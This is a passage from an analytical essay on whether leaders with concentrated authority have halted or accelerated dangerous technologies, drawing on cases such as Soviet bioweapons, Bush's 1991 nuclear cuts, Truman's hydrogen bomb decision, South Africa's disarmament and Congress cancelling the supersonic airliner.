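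Gorbachev seems to have given at least one order to stop. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, who defected in 1992, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* that Gorbachev signed a decree in May 1990 ending the organisation's offensive work. Alibek had drafted the decree, but when the signed version came back, he found that his superior had added a paragraph requiring Biopreparat to keep its facilities ready for further production. If Alibek's account is right, officials could comply with the decree and still preserve much of what it was supposed to end.

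### Yeltsin's decree

In 1992 Yeltsin publicly admitted that the programme had existed, and on 11 April he ordered an end to it. By September his government had told the United States and Britain that it had stopped offensive research, halved the staff of the military biological programmes and dissolved the department responsible. It also promised access to military sites.

Leitenberg thinks Yeltsin assumed that a decree would be enough. Yeltsin had promised to dismiss the military officials who ran the programme, but he left them in their jobs, although they had advised him that January to continue it. In January 1993 The Spectator (1993) reported signs that people were disobeying his order. Russian negotiators then stalled the talks on access, which ended in 1996. By then Yeltsin had lost interest.

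The order's effect varied between sites. American and European programmes paid to convert the Biopreparat and agriculture ministry plants to civilian work, which let foreigners inside to confirm the change. The Defence Ministry's three main laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg testified in 2014. Ford (2019), an American assistant secretary of state, complained in the speech *Biosecurity, Biological Weapons Nonproliferation, and Their Future* that Russia had never properly declared the programme over and that Putin had gone back to denying it had existed. This does not prove that weapons work continued in the closed laboratories. NTI's *Russia Biological Overview* describes considerable uncertainty about whether Russia has dismantled what it inherited.

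Secrecy reduces the number of people who can object to a leader's order, but it also reduces the number who can report that nobody is carrying it out. Neither Nixon nor Gorbachev had an independent way to check. The information came instead from a CIA officer who volunteered it, a Senate committee and a Soviet defector. A leader who can easily order a halt because few people need persuading may therefore find it very hard to know whether it has happened.

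### Three weeks in September 1991

President George H. W. Bush's Presidential Nuclear Initiatives are the best evidence that a leader can bring about restraint quickly. On 5 September 1991, two weeks after a failed coup against Gorbachev, Bush told the National Security Council that he wanted a dramatic set of arms reductions. He announced them on television on 27 September. By comparison, START, the previous treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, had taken almost a decade to negotiate.

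Bush was worried about who would control Soviet warheads if the country broke up. Most of his cuts were to tactical nuclear weapons, the shorter-range kinds meant for use on or near a battlefield. Soviet tactical weapons were a particular concern because they were widely dispersed and easy to move.

Very few people worked on the plan. Koch (2012), in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992*, recounts that Brigadier General Gary Curtin gathered officers from each of the armed services on 6 September. The officers wanted to hold weapons back for future bargaining with Moscow, but Curtin told them that Colin Powell, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, wanted measures the United States could carry out immediately. They put together a package within days. The State Department and the arms control agency learned of it only a few days before the speech, and the CIA supplied data on Soviet forces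 without being told why.

The table sets out the main promises on tactical weapons, including those that Yeltsin added after the Soviet Union broke up.

| Tactical weapons | Bush, 27 September 1991 | Gorbachev, 5 October 1991 | Yeltsin, 29 January 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground-launched | Destroy all: about 1,700 warheads in Europe and 400 in the United States | Destroy all artillery shells, short-range missile warheads and mines | Confirmed this |
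| Naval | Take them off ships, attack submarines and land-based aircraft, and destroy about half | Remove them too, and destroy some | Destroy a third |
| Air defence | None left to cut | Store them centrally and destroy some | Destroy half |
| Air-launched | No cut, though NATO decided in October to halve its bombs in Europe | Withdraw them from front-line units if the United States did the same | Destroy half |

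Bush also took long-range bombers off alert, and the Air Force obeyed at once. On 28 September crews at all 11 Strategic Air Command bases taxied their aircraft away from the alert areas. By the end of the day no American bomber was on alert, for the first time in over 30 years. The bomber alerts had not resumed when Koch wrote in 2012.

Gorbachev answered eight days after Bush's speech, promising to take 503 long-range missiles off alert as well. An American delegation had just landed in Moscow to urge him to reciprocate when the Foreign Ministry handed it the text of his reply.

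Some of the promises on both sides required little or no sacrifice. Soviet bombers were not routinely on alert, so standing them down changed little. The 503 missiles included some that Moscow had already deactivated, according to an analysis published by The Black Vault, an archive of declassified documents. The Senate had voted earlier that month against funding three of the missile programmes that Bush cancelled. But the American stockpile still fell by nearly half, from 21,392 warheads in December 1990 to 10,979 in December 1994.

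Koch's interviewees agreed that Bush was the driving force. In spring 1991 Powell proposed scrapping nuclear artillery shells. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney opposed the idea, as did his policy chief and all four service chiefs. In September, when Bush insisted, they accepted much deeper cuts. This is unusually good evidence for the effect of a leader's authority, because mostly the same officials considered a similar proposal twice in a few months. But the coup had also changed their view of the Soviet Union in the meantime, so its effect is hard to separate from that of Bush's insistence.

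Powell's staff and many senior naval officers were ready to give Bush deeper cuts than he got, but Cheney's civilian advisers wanted to keep many of both the ground and the naval weapons in storage. Cheney settled on destroying all of the ground weapons and about half of the naval ones.

### Promises that nobody could check

The initiatives moved quickly partly because they involved no treaties or inspections. The two governments agreed only to send each other reports. The Russian reports became less and less informative, and then the exchanges stopped.

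The promises were also difficult to measure. Yeltsin offered to destroy a third of one kind of weapon and half of another, but outsiders who didn't know the totals couldn't tell how many weapons that meant. The term "central storage" was ambiguous too. Many American observers expected Moscow to move the warheads to a few sites far from operational bases, but Koch concludes that it seems to have meant only that a Defence Ministry directorate would look after them, wherever they were.

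Doubts about Russian compliance began within a year or two. American officials have since accused Russia of keeping nuclear warheads for its ground forces, though Gorbachev and Yeltsin had both promised to give those warheads up. Several Russian officials have denied that the initiatives still bind Russia. In 2023 Putin said that Russia had moved tactical nuclear weapons into Belarus, one of the republics that had worried Bush in 1991.

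None of the American officials Koch interviewed thought the initiatives had failed. They were judging their own work, but their reasoning is sound in this case. The United States was willing to make nearly all of its cuts alone, so even partial Russian cuts were a gain. The same reasoning would not apply to a weapon the United States would give up only if Russia did.

### What the next president undid

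President Jimmy Carter made two well-known decisions to hold back nuclear technology, and his successor, Ronald Reagan, reversed both. On 7 April 1977 Carter indefinitely deferred commercial reprocessing, which extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel. Plutonium can be used in bombs, and Carter hoped other countries would follow his example, but Britain, France and Japan continued reprocessing. Reagan lifted the deferral in October 1981.

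Carter's order lasted four and a half years, but American companies stayed out of reprocessing for decades. The owners of a large, nearly finished plant at Barnwell, South Carolina, abandoned it in 1983. Fresh uranium was cheap, reprocessing was expensive, and investors could not rule out that a later president would change the policy again.

On 7 April 1978, Carter deferred production of the neutron bomb, a small nuclear warhead that killed more by radiation than by blast and was intended for use against Soviet tanks in Europe. He said that his final decision would depend on Soviet restraint. That October he allowed the manufacture of key components, which kept the option open, and Reagan ordered full production in August 1981. The warheads were for Lance missiles and artillery, so they were among the weapons that Bush's 1991 order eliminated.

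U.S. government policy on risky virus research has also gone back and forth. In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, the Obama administration paused new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The National Institutes of Health, the main federal funder of medical research, lifted the pause in December 2017, during Donald Trump's first term. In May 2025, Trump signed an order that cut off federal funding for such research in countries such as China and suspended federally funded work in the United States until officials had written a new policy.

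The 2014 pause met its own standard. The administration had presented it as temporary while experts reviewed the risks, and the government lifted it once it had a new system for vetting proposals. Obama's science office had recommended the outline of that system in January 2017, days before he left office. Because the pause had a stated condition for ending, it is easier to judge than Carter's "indefinite" deferral.

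Joe Biden's order on AI was shorter-lived. The Executive Office of the President's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023) dates from 30 October 2023, and Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Among many other things, it told federal agencies to write guidelines for testing AI systems and required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government, but it did not halt any AI development. It is therefore evidence of how easily a successor can cancel an order, but not of how long a halt in AI would last.

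| Decision | What reversed it | Did the activity return? |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons, Nixon, 1969 | Nothing | No |
| Plutonium reprocessing, Carter, 1977 | Reagan's decision, October 1981 | No commercial plant opened |
| Neutron bomb, Carter, 1978 | Reagan's decision, August 1981 | Yes, until Bush's 1991 order |
| Ground-launched tactical weapons, Bush, 1991 | Nothing | No |
| Funding for some virus research, Obama, 2014 | National Institutes of Health, December 2017 | Yes, until the 2025 restrictions |
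| AI order, Biden, 2023 | Trump's revocation, January 2025 | The order had not stopped any |

Carter's and Biden's decisions were all reversed by their immediate successors, a much higher rate than the 30 per cent chance of reversal in the earlier numerical example. But these cases are well known partly because they were reversed, so they can't be used to estimate the typical rate of reversal.

### Why some halts lasted

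Treaties only partly explain whether restraint lasts. The United States has kept to the Biological Weapons Convention, but it had already destroyed its stocks by the time the treaty took effect. The Soviet Union was also bound by the convention but violated it for as long as the country existed. Bush's withdrawal of ground-launched weapons lasted without a treaty. He tried to secure some of his other proposals by treaty. START II, signed in January 1993, would have removed multiple warheads from land-based missiles, but it never took effect.

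A treaty or statute might still have saved some of the decisions that were later reversed. Reagan could reverse Carter's deferrals, and Trump could revoke Biden's order, without going to Congress. A law would at least have required them to win votes for repeal. The Soviet case suggests that legal commitments work only where somebody can detect a violation and challenge it. Unlike Soviet leaders, American presidents have to reckon with Congress, the courts and the press.

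Orders to stop have lasted better when the weapons were physically destroyed. The United States has not rebuilt its biological arsenal or its nuclear artillery shells, and doing so would take years. Carter, by contrast, allowed work on the neutron bomb's components, which made it easier for Reagan to produce the weapon. Pauses in research destroy even less, because scientists keep their knowledge and usually their laboratories. Destroying weapons can also leave a government able to make more. Moscow's plan in 1986, for example, was to eliminate the stockpile but keep the factories.

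But governments are most willing to destroy things they no longer want, so the weapons' low value may explain both why they were destroyed and why the halt lasted. By 1991 many naval officers saw tactical nuclear weapons as a nuisance that complicated port visits. Powell considered nuclear artillery irrelevant because conventional weapons had become so accurate. With Germany reunified, short-range weapons based there would have exploded on German soil if fired.

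Reprocessing is the most useful case for separating these explanations. It stayed halted because it was unprofitable, even though no statute prohibited it, the Barnwell plant was still standing, and Reagan wanted the industry to go ahead. The halt on the neutron bomb had no more legal protection than the halt on reprocessing, but the Reagan administration wanted the weapon and ended the halt within seven months of taking office. A treaty prohibited the Soviet biological weapons programme, but powerful officials valued the programme and kept it going.

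Low value is therefore the best single explanation, but it is circular if the only evidence of low value is that nobody revived the technology. For reprocessing and tactical nuclear weapons, there is independent evidence from costs and from what military officers said at the time. A technology's value can also change. The Navy kept some of its nuclear cruise missiles in storage after 1991, and the Pentagon decided to retire them almost 19 years later. In 2018 the first Trump administration proposed a new one in response to Russia. Biden tried to cancel it, but Congress kept funding it and in 2023 required the Navy to have it ready by 2034. Retiring the old missiles didn't prevent the programme from coming back, but it means a president who wants the weapon must wait years for it.

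## How often does concentrated authority speed a technology up instead?

In the best data, which cover nuclear weapons, concentrated authority is associated more with pursuing the technology than with leaving it alone. Personal dictatorships have spent two to three times as large a share of their years trying to build the bomb as other governments have. Elected leaders have also used their authority this way. President Harry Truman, for example, ordered work on the hydrogen bomb against the advice of his government's nuclear scientists. The evidence on how often powerful leaders stop programmes is much weaker.

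### Truman and the hydrogen bomb

In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, earlier than most American officials had expected. Some wanted to respond with a crash programme to build the "Super", or hydrogen bomb, in which an ordinary atomic bomb would set off a much larger fusion explosion. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of American nuclear weapons, asked its scientific advisers for their opinion. The General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, replied on 30 October that none of its members was willing to endorse the idea.

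The committee gave a concerted effort to build the Super a better than even chance of success within five years, although only a full test could show whether a design worked. Its members objected mainly to the destruction the weapon would cause. Once engineers could ignite the fuel, they could make the explosion larger just by adding more deuterium, a cheap form of hydrogen. The committee expected a bomb hundreds of times as powerful as existing ones, which would devastate hundreds of square miles and kill vast numbers of civilians.

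The members also thought the United States did not need the Super. If the Soviet Union built one and used it, they reasoned, the large American stock of atomic bombs could do comparable damage in return. They did not oppose nuclear weapons in general, and in the same report they recommended more work on atomic weapons for the battlefield and a study of how to produce more bomb material.

Six members, including Oppenheimer, wanted the United States to commit unconditionally to not developing the weapon. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called it "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" but proposed inviting other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. They thought existing instruments could probably detect a test that broke the pledge. At Oppenheimer's 1954 security clearance hearing, a lawyer asked him whether the majority had opposed only a crash programme,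 as people sometimes say. "No. It opposed the program," he answered, according to Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, though he also said that members had told the commission their opposition could not be permanent.

The five commissioners were divided too. Three of them, including the chairman, David Lilienthal, opposed going ahead, while Gordon Dean and Lewis Strauss leaned in favor. Strauss later resisted Eisenhower's pause in nuclear testing. In their memorandum to Truman, printed in the US State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, the commissioners acknowledged that they could not finally resolve the problem among themselves.

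Truman asked Lilienthal, Secretary of State Dean Acheson and Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson for advice. Johnson wanted the bomb, and so did the Joint Chiefs, who argued that it would be intolerable for the Soviet Union alone to have it. Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, also pressed for it. Acheson sided with Johnson, and Lilienthal signed their joint recommendation despite his misgivings. When the three men met Truman on 31 January 1950, he asked whether the Russians could build the weapon. They said yes, and he decided that the United States had no choice. The meeting lasted about seven minutes, and he announced the decision the same day.

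The best argument for Truman's decision is that Stalin would not have held back if the United States had. Sakharov, who was already working on the Soviet hydrogen bomb, later wrote that Soviet leaders would have seen American restraint as a trick or weakness. The United States tested its first full-scale device in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a comparable bomb three years later. Herbert York, who had directed one of the American weapons laboratories, defended the committee's advice in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, arguing that the United States could have waited safely because it had powerful atomic bombs and could have caught up soon after a Soviet test. Both men may have been right, since a halt can be safe for the country that tries it even if it doesn't restrain a rival.

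Truman overrode his scientific advisers and most of the commission that would have to build the hydrogen bomb. If the commission had held a veto, it would have blocked the project. Congress probably would have approved it, because the bomb had so much support there. As in 1969, letting one person decide led to a different outcome than requiring every agency to agree would have, but perhaps not a different one than a majority vote would have.

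Lee DuBridge signed the majority's statement in 1949, and twenty years later he was Nixon's science adviser and doubted the value of biological weapons. Both times, opponents of a weapon argued that the existing nuclear arsenal made it unnecessary. The argument succeeded with Nixon but not with Truman. Nixon had no more formal authority over weapons than Truman did, so the outcomes more likely differed because the military badly wanted the hydrogen bomb, whereas Wheeler was willing to give way on biological weapons.

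### South Africa's bombs

South Africa is the only country that has built its own nuclear weapons and then given them up. Three former Soviet republics also gave up weapons, but they had inherited them and never had operational control, as the political scientist Jacques Hymans points out in *The Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation*.

South African Prime Minister John Vorster approved developing a nuclear explosive in 1974. Under his successor, P. W. Botha, the work became a weapons programme, and by 1989 the country had six bombs and part of a seventh. The government feared Soviet and Cuban support for its enemies in the region, and hoped that revealing the bombs in a crisis would force Western countries to help. The white minority elected a parliament, so South Africa was not a personal dictatorship, but parliament never voted on the bombs, and only the ministers directly involved knew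 about them.

F. W. de Klerk, who had learned of the programme as the minister responsible for energy, became president in September 1989 and soon decided to end it. Cuban troops were leaving Angola, the Cold War was ending, and he wanted to end South Africa's international isolation. Some observers suspect that he also didn't want a black majority government to inherit the bombs. Technicians secretly took them apart in 1990 and 1991. In July 1991 South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bars most countries from having nuclear weapons, without admitting that it had ever had any. De Klerk told parliament about the bombs on 24 March 1993.

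The authority that let de Klerk stop the programme was largely the same authority that had let Vorster and Botha start it. In each case a prime minister or president could act after consulting a few people, and secrecy kept everyone else from objecting. An open vote might not have stopped Vorster, since his party had a large majority, but foreign governments would have been a bigger obstacle. In August 1977 a Soviet satellite spotted a test site in the Kalahari, and South Africa called off its test preparations under pressure from the United States, the Soviet Union and others. If the whole programme had been public, that pressure would have started earlier and lasted longer.

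Concentrated authority took South Africa from no bombs to six and back to none, with about a decade of nuclear risk in between. It looks like a source of restraint only if we consider de Klerk's decision alone. The bombs had lost most of their purpose by 1990, so a committee that knew about them might also have agreed to give them up, though perhaps more slowly and with leaks.

### Do personal dictators seek the bomb more often?

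For years, statistical studies found that democracies and dictatorships were about equally likely to seek nuclear weapons. Way and Weeks (2012), in *Making it Personal*, argued that the studies found this because they treated all dictatorships alike. They distinguished dictatorships in which a party or a group of officers can restrain the leader from "personalist" ones, in which one person dominates the army, the party and the state. They identified personalist regimes mainly with eight questions, such as whether the leader personally controlled the security forces and whether high office depended on the leader's favour. On this measure Stalin and Mao were personalist rulers, but Khrushchev was not.

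Way and Weeks compared how often personalist and other governments were pursuing the bomb after the Second World War. Their data had nearly 8,000 observations from 188 countries, each covering one country in one year. They dropped a country from the sample once it had nuclear weapons. Because scholars disagree about when some programmes began and ended, Way and Weeks ran the analysis with two sets of dates.

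| Result | Singh and Way's dates | Jo and Gartzke's dates |
|---|---|---|
| Share of personalist years spent pursuing the bomb | 7.0% | 5.4% |
| Share of other governments' years | 2.1% | 2.7% |
| Odds of pursuit, personalist compared with others | 4.95 times | 6.11 times |
| Chance of starting a programme in a given year, personalist compared with others | 2.5 to 3.0 times | 2.4 to 3.2 times |

The odds in the table are adjusted for wealth, military and industrial strength, and the number of neighbouring countries. They exclude countries with economies too small for a bomb programme. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. If other governments pursue the bomb in 2 per cent of years, a government with odds about five times as high would pursue it in roughly 9 per cent of years.

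Personalist rulers might simply be slow. Libya alone spent 33 years on a failed programme, which adds many years to the personalist total. The last row removes this problem by covering only when programmes started. The difference there is smaller but doesn't disappear, and it is less certain because the two sets of dates contain only 17 and 15 starts.

Dictatorships without a dominant leader did not differ clearly from democracies, which suggests that the number of people who can restrain the leader matters more than whether the country holds elections. This pattern is the strongest statistical evidence that concentrated authority can speed up a dangerous technology. But Way and Weeks explain it both by the weaker domestic opposition personalist rulers face and by their stronger motive, since a bomb could deter foreign governments from overthrowing them. The data can't show how much each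 contributes. A president with the same freedom to act but no fear of invasion might be much less interested in the bomb.

### Which leader has the power

Who holds power seems to matter as well as how much they have. Fuhrmann and Horowitz (2013), in *When Leaders Matter*, studied 1,322 leaders in office between 1945 and 2000 to see whether former rebels were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons. They expected former rebels to value national independence, distrust allies' promises and accept more risk.

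Fuhrmann and Horowitz list 41 leaders in 16 countries who pursued the bomb. Of these, 29 were former rebels, although former rebels account for only about 36 per cent of the observations in the sample. After allowing for alliances, wealth, civil wars and other differences, they estimate that a former rebel has nearly a 25 per cent chance of pursuing the bomb in a given year, against about 4 per cent for an otherwise similar leader. These percentages are for leaders who have just taken office, so they overstate the risk in a typical year.

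The size of the effect is open to doubt. Half of the 29 former rebels led France or Yugoslavia, where leaders changed often and each new one inherited the same programme. The definition of a rebel is also broad enough to include Charles de Gaulle, who fought in uniform against the German occupation. Fuhrmann and Horowitz's model implies that a former rebel as chancellor of West Germany in 1974 would have raised the chance of a bomb programme from 28 to 76 per cent, which seems too high for a country that relied on American protection. Still, the association with rebel experience held up when they looked only at the start of programmes, only at changes within countries, and only at leaders who came to power by regular means.

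The link between having been a rebel and pursuing the bomb also held up in a model that accounted for personalist rule. Former rebels had about seven times the odds of pursuing the bomb. Personalist governments had about three times the odds of other governments, though the statistical support for that result was weaker. Part of the danger of personal rule may therefore come from the kind of people who achieve it, since someone who has risked death to overthrow a government is more likely to become a dictator than a cautious civil servant is.

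A leader's education may matter too. Yukawa examined leaders from 1945 to 2000 and found that those who had studied in Western countries were generally less likely to pursue nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

Hymans explains nuclear decisions by how leaders see their nation. Drawing on case studies of France, Australia, Argentina and India, Hymans argues that the leaders who want the bomb are usually "oppositional nationalists", who believe their country is naturally at odds with an outside enemy and at least that enemy's equal. This mix of fear and pride makes the bomb feel necessary to them, whereas most other leaders never want it much. Forecasters in the 1960s expected 15 to 25 nuclear-armed states by the end of the 1970s. When Hymans wrote, three decades after that, there were still fewer than ten, although dozens of countries had the technical capacity.

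One of his examples is Atal Behari Vajpayee, who became prime minister of India in March 1998. In an article for Smith College, Hymans recounts that within weeks Vajpayee told his men "there was no need for much thought", and India tested nuclear weapons that May. Vajpayee needed to consult hardly anyone about the tests, even though he led a coalition government in a parliamentary democracy and so, by Tsebelis's count, should have faced several veto players.

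If Hymans is right, most leaders with sole authority over a nuclear programme would choose restraint, and a few would go ahead regardless of the consequences. A system in which several people must agree would depend less on which kind of leader a country happened to have. However, it is hard to identify what Hymans calls an oppositional nationalist without being influenced by what the leader did about the bomb. Rebel experience is a cruder measure, but researchers can record it before they know how the leader behaved.

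### New leaders and abandoned programmes

If individual leaders matter this much, replacing one should sometimes end a programme. The Belfer Center's seminar announcement *Same as the Old Boss* reports that new leaders are likely to abandon nuclear efforts their predecessors began. In Good Authority's *Why did Iran make a nuclear deal now*, the political scientist Rupal Mehta counts 36 states that have started nuclear weapons activity since 1945, of which 27 have stopped. In 14 of the 27, a new leader had taken office less than a year before the start of the talks that permanently ended the programme.

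Whether Mehta's 14 out of 27 is a lot depends on how often leaders change. In Fuhrmann and Horowitz's sample, each leader appears in about five calendar years on average, including partial years at the start and end, so a random date would fall within a year of a new leader's arrival perhaps a quarter of the time. Mehta's figure is about double that, which suggests a real effect unless these countries changed leaders unusually often. A better test would compare the states that stopped with those that had new leaders and carried on, such as North Korea under Kim Jong Un.

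New leaders also rarely acted only on their own initiative. Mehta finds that most of the governments that stopped were responding to American offers of military or economic help in place of sanctions. In her main recent example, Iran's 2015 nuclear deal, the new leader was President Hassan Rouhani. But Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, supreme leader since 1989, had the final say and was pessimistic about the talks. The change of president may therefore have mattered even though the person with the most authority stayed the same.

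A link with new leaders also does not mean that concentrated authority causes restraint. Australia and Italy, two of Mehta's 14 cases, were parliamentary democracies. The link could exist simply because new governments find it less embarrassing to abandon policies they never defended.

A weapons programme is also easier to stop when it would be easy to restart. Mattiacci and Jones, in a statistical study summarised by the Rising Powers Initiative, found that countries with more nuclear know-how and equipment were more likely to seek the bomb, but also more likely to reverse course, because they could resume more easily later. South Africa fits this pattern, since it dismantled its bombs but kept the highly enriched uranium under international inspection.

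### When personal rule cripples a programme

Leaders with great personal power often struggle to finish the projects they start. Hymans argues in *Botching the Bomb* (2012) that many nuclear programmes fail because of how their governments run them. In an interview with The Diplomat (2012), he said that most nuclear projects begun before about 1970 belonged to states with professional bureaucracies, which let scientists and engineers work to a high standard. Most later attempts came from states where politics and personal loyalty dominated the bureaucracy and stifled that professionalism.

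Iraq is one of his cases. According to a review of his work by the Carnegie Endowment (2013), the Iraqi project was slowly making progress until Hussein Kamel, a relative of Saddam Hussein, took it over in 1987. Kamel threw the organisation into disorder and abruptly switched to a different method of enriching uranium. To make up time, he bought equipment on the black market, which exposed the work to foreign scrutiny.

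Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who interviewed scientists from the Iraqi and Libyan programmes, thinks neglect did more harm than meddling. In Good Authority's *Why some dictators are more likely to get nuclear weapons* (2016), she describes Libyan laboratories that stood empty because staff disliked the commute or had taken second jobs. In Iraq, the programme's managers hid major failures from Saddam, who suspected this but had no institution capable of checking. Both rulers had weakened the state to protect their own power, which made it much harder for them to supervise a programme than to launch one.

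Personal rule doesn't always have this effect. Stalin got the bomb in 1949, four years after his programme began, and Mao got it in 1964, nine years after his began. Way and Weeks point out that a dictator can dominate a state that still has a highly developed bureaucracy, as Stalin did. Braut-Hegghammer thinks Iraq came dangerously close to a breakthrough before the 1991 Gulf War interrupted its programme.

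A failed weapons programme can later be mistaken for restraint, even though nobody decided against the weapon. Muammar Gaddafi gave up Libya's nuclear programme in 2003, but the concession is less impressive because the programme was failing and he wanted better relations with the United States and Britain. His fate may have made similar decisions less likely. The Wilson Center warns that authoritarian leaders may now associate ending a nuclear programme with losing power and their lives.

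### Why a collection of halts proves little

Counting only the halts that powerful leaders ordered is what researchers call selection on the outcome. Way and Weeks's figures show how misleading it can be. Personalist dictators pursued the bomb in about 70 of every 1,000 years of their rule, compared with about 21 of every 1,000 for other governments. Someone who collected only the dictators' years without pursuit would have about 930 examples of them leaving the bomb alone, and would miss that they pursued it more than three times as often as other governments.

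A fair comparison needs all four combinations of authority and outcome. The table places some of the best-known cases.

| | Restraint | Advance |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrated authority | Nixon renounces toxins, 1970; Gorbachev stops testing, 1985; de Klerk dismantles South Africa's bombs, 1990–91; Bush withdraws tactical weapons, 1991; Mitterrand stops testing, 1992 | Truman orders work on the hydrogen bomb, 1950; Khrushchev resumes testing, 1961; Brezhnev's government expands its biological weapons programme, 1971; Vorster and Botha build South Africa's bombs, 1974–89; Reagan orders the neutron bomb, 1981; Chirac resumes testing, 1995 |
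| Dispersed authority | Congress stops American nuclear tests, 1992 | French coalition governments pursue the bomb, 1954–58; Congress funds a nuclear cruise missile that Biden tried to cancel |

Neither the top row nor the bottom row favours restraint. The bottom row is short partly because collective decisions attract less attention, and adding halts by other legislatures and by voters would lengthen it. France's early nuclear programme shows that dispersed authority doesn't guarantee caution. Six prime ministers pursued the bomb in about four years, according to Fuhrmann and Horowitz, and the work survived the fall of each government. Once the programme was running, changing the policy would have required agreement that the short-lived coalitions probably could not reach.

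Rates calculated from this table would be misleading, because its cases were chosen for their fame. The dates in Way and Weeks's appendix offer a slightly fairer sample. By Singh and Way's count, eight countries pursued the bomb and stopped before getting it. Strong rulers were in charge when Egypt, Libya, South Korea and Taiwan stopped, though the last two were under heavy American pressure. In Argentina and Brazil, elected civilians ended programmes that dated from military rule, and in Australia a newly elected government ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Iraq stopped because it lost a war and had to accept inspections. No single type of authority dominates the list, and several of the governments were responding to a much more powerful country.

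Maas has assembled a much broader collection of about 160 candidate cases of technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built. In his Verfassungsblog essay, he gives six kinds of reason for long delays, and only one is a top-down government decision. The others include cultural preferences, bureaucratic infighting and earlier investments that drew money elsewhere. The essay's examples don't suggest that restraint usually comes from a single leader. Even in the Soviet Union, it was a committee that ended OGAS, a plan for an early version of the internet.

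Maas finds that restraint by one country was more likely when a single institution had strong control over a technology. He also lists public aversion and long development times with no profitable products along the way as factors. The first factor gives some support to the case for concentrated authority, though the institution may be an agency or a laboratory rather than a leader.

A common objection to collections like this is that some of the technologies did not work well. Batteries in the early twentieth century stored far less energy than petrol, so buyers who wanted to drive long distances had a practical reason to reject electric cars. Maas suggests instead that electric cars lost ground because buyers thought petrol cars more masculine and better suited to touring. Nuclear-powered aircraft, another of his examples, were expensive as well as dangerous. Any kind of authority will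 drop a technology that fails on its merits, so such cases don't help compare leaders with committees.

But as Maas warns, hindsight can make an abandoned technology look more hopeless than it was. The General Advisory Committee's report raised serious technical doubts about the hydrogen bomb, and if Truman had taken the committee's advice, historians might now describe the bomb as an impractical idea that nobody needed. He rejected the advice, and a workable device existed within three years.

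A fair sample would therefore have to meet several conditions:

- It would start from technologies that a government or company could plausibly have built and had reason to want, judged by what people knew at the time.
- It would include every occasion when somebody could have stopped or started the work, even if they decided nothing.
- Researchers would classify authority separately for each decision, and before looking at the outcome. Vajpayee's India was a democracy with a coalition government, but very few people controlled its nuclear tests.
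- They would record how much the decider valued the technology, what rivals were doing, and whether outsiders applied pressure.
- They would count starting and stopping separately, and follow each halt long enough to see whether it lasted.

Way and Weeks come closest to answering this for the start of nuclear programmes, because they began with nearly all countries, not just the famous cases. But they drop a country from their sample as soon as it gets the bomb, so the sample can't be used to study who gives up a finished weapon. South Africa is the only country that has given up nuclear weapons it built itself.

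## Has restraint come from parliaments, voters and scientists?

Parliaments, voters and scientists have all held back technologies that powerful people wanted. In March 1971, sixteen months after Nixon renounced biological weapons, Congress cut off money for a supersonic airliner he was trying to save. In 1974 molecular biologists stopped some gene-splicing experiments because eleven colleagues asked them to. In 1978 Austrians voted against opening a finished nuclear power station. Swedish politicians put off a decision on nuclear weapons for so long that most of the country turned against having them. These halts generally took longer to arrange than a leader's order, but all except the biologists' pause, which was temporary from the start, have lasted about half a century.

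### Congress ends the supersonic airliner

The supersonic transport (SST) was Boeing's planned 1,800-mile-an-hour rival to the British-French Concorde and the Soviet Tu-144. The project had cost $864 million over seven years by March 1971, according to Papers Past's *Fate of S.S.T. in balance*. Costs kept rising, and environmentalists warned that the aircraft would be too noisy and might damage the ozone layer or alter the climate. In *Statement About House Approval of Funds for the Supersonic Transport Program*, Nixon pledged not to begin production until the government had dealt with every environmental concern, but he wanted Boeing to finish the two prototypes.

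Congress had supported the project for a decade. The House narrowly approved more money in May 1970, but the Senate voted against it in December by 52 to 41, according to Papers Past's *Senate to vote on S.S.T*. The two chambers agreed to fund the work until the end of March and then vote again. On 18 March the House reversed its position and voted 217 to 204 to delete $134 million for the prototypes, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *SST I*.

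The Senate's Appropriations Committee still voted 17 to 5 to continue the project. Supporters' last count of the full Senate, reported in Time's *How the SST Died*, showed 49 against the plane, 47 for it and two Republicans wavering. Nixon telephoned one of them, John Sherman Cooper, and wrote to the other, Margaret Chase Smith. Vice President Spiro Agnew was ready to break a tie. Both senators voted no, and the Senate rejected the project by 51 to 46 on 24 March. Time called the defeat as sharp a rebuke to Nixon as the Senate's rejection of two of his Supreme Court nominees.

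The House then reversed itself again, voting 201 to 195 on 12 May to revive the airliner, according to the roll-call record in Voteview's *92nd Congress > House > Vote 51*. A week later the Senate refused by 58 to 37, a much wider margin than in March. The Press' *S.S.T. VOTE* (1971) reports that senators then voted 92 to 3 to compensate the manufacturers and airlines that had invested in the airliner.

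Work on the airliner was already under way, but both chambers had to approve new money for it to continue, so in Tsebelis's terms the default outcome was a halt. The House therefore could not restart it alone in May, and Nixon had much less influence than in 1969, when he could end a weapons programme with an announcement. If the decision had been his alone, Boeing would almost certainly have finished the prototypes.

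The vote may have stopped a product that would have failed anyway. Concorde entered service in 1976 and never sold well. But the American plane's poor prospects were much less obvious to the people voting than they are now. Industry and labour unions wanted it, the president lobbied for it personally, and it would have survived in March if three senators had voted yes instead of no.

### The biologists' pause

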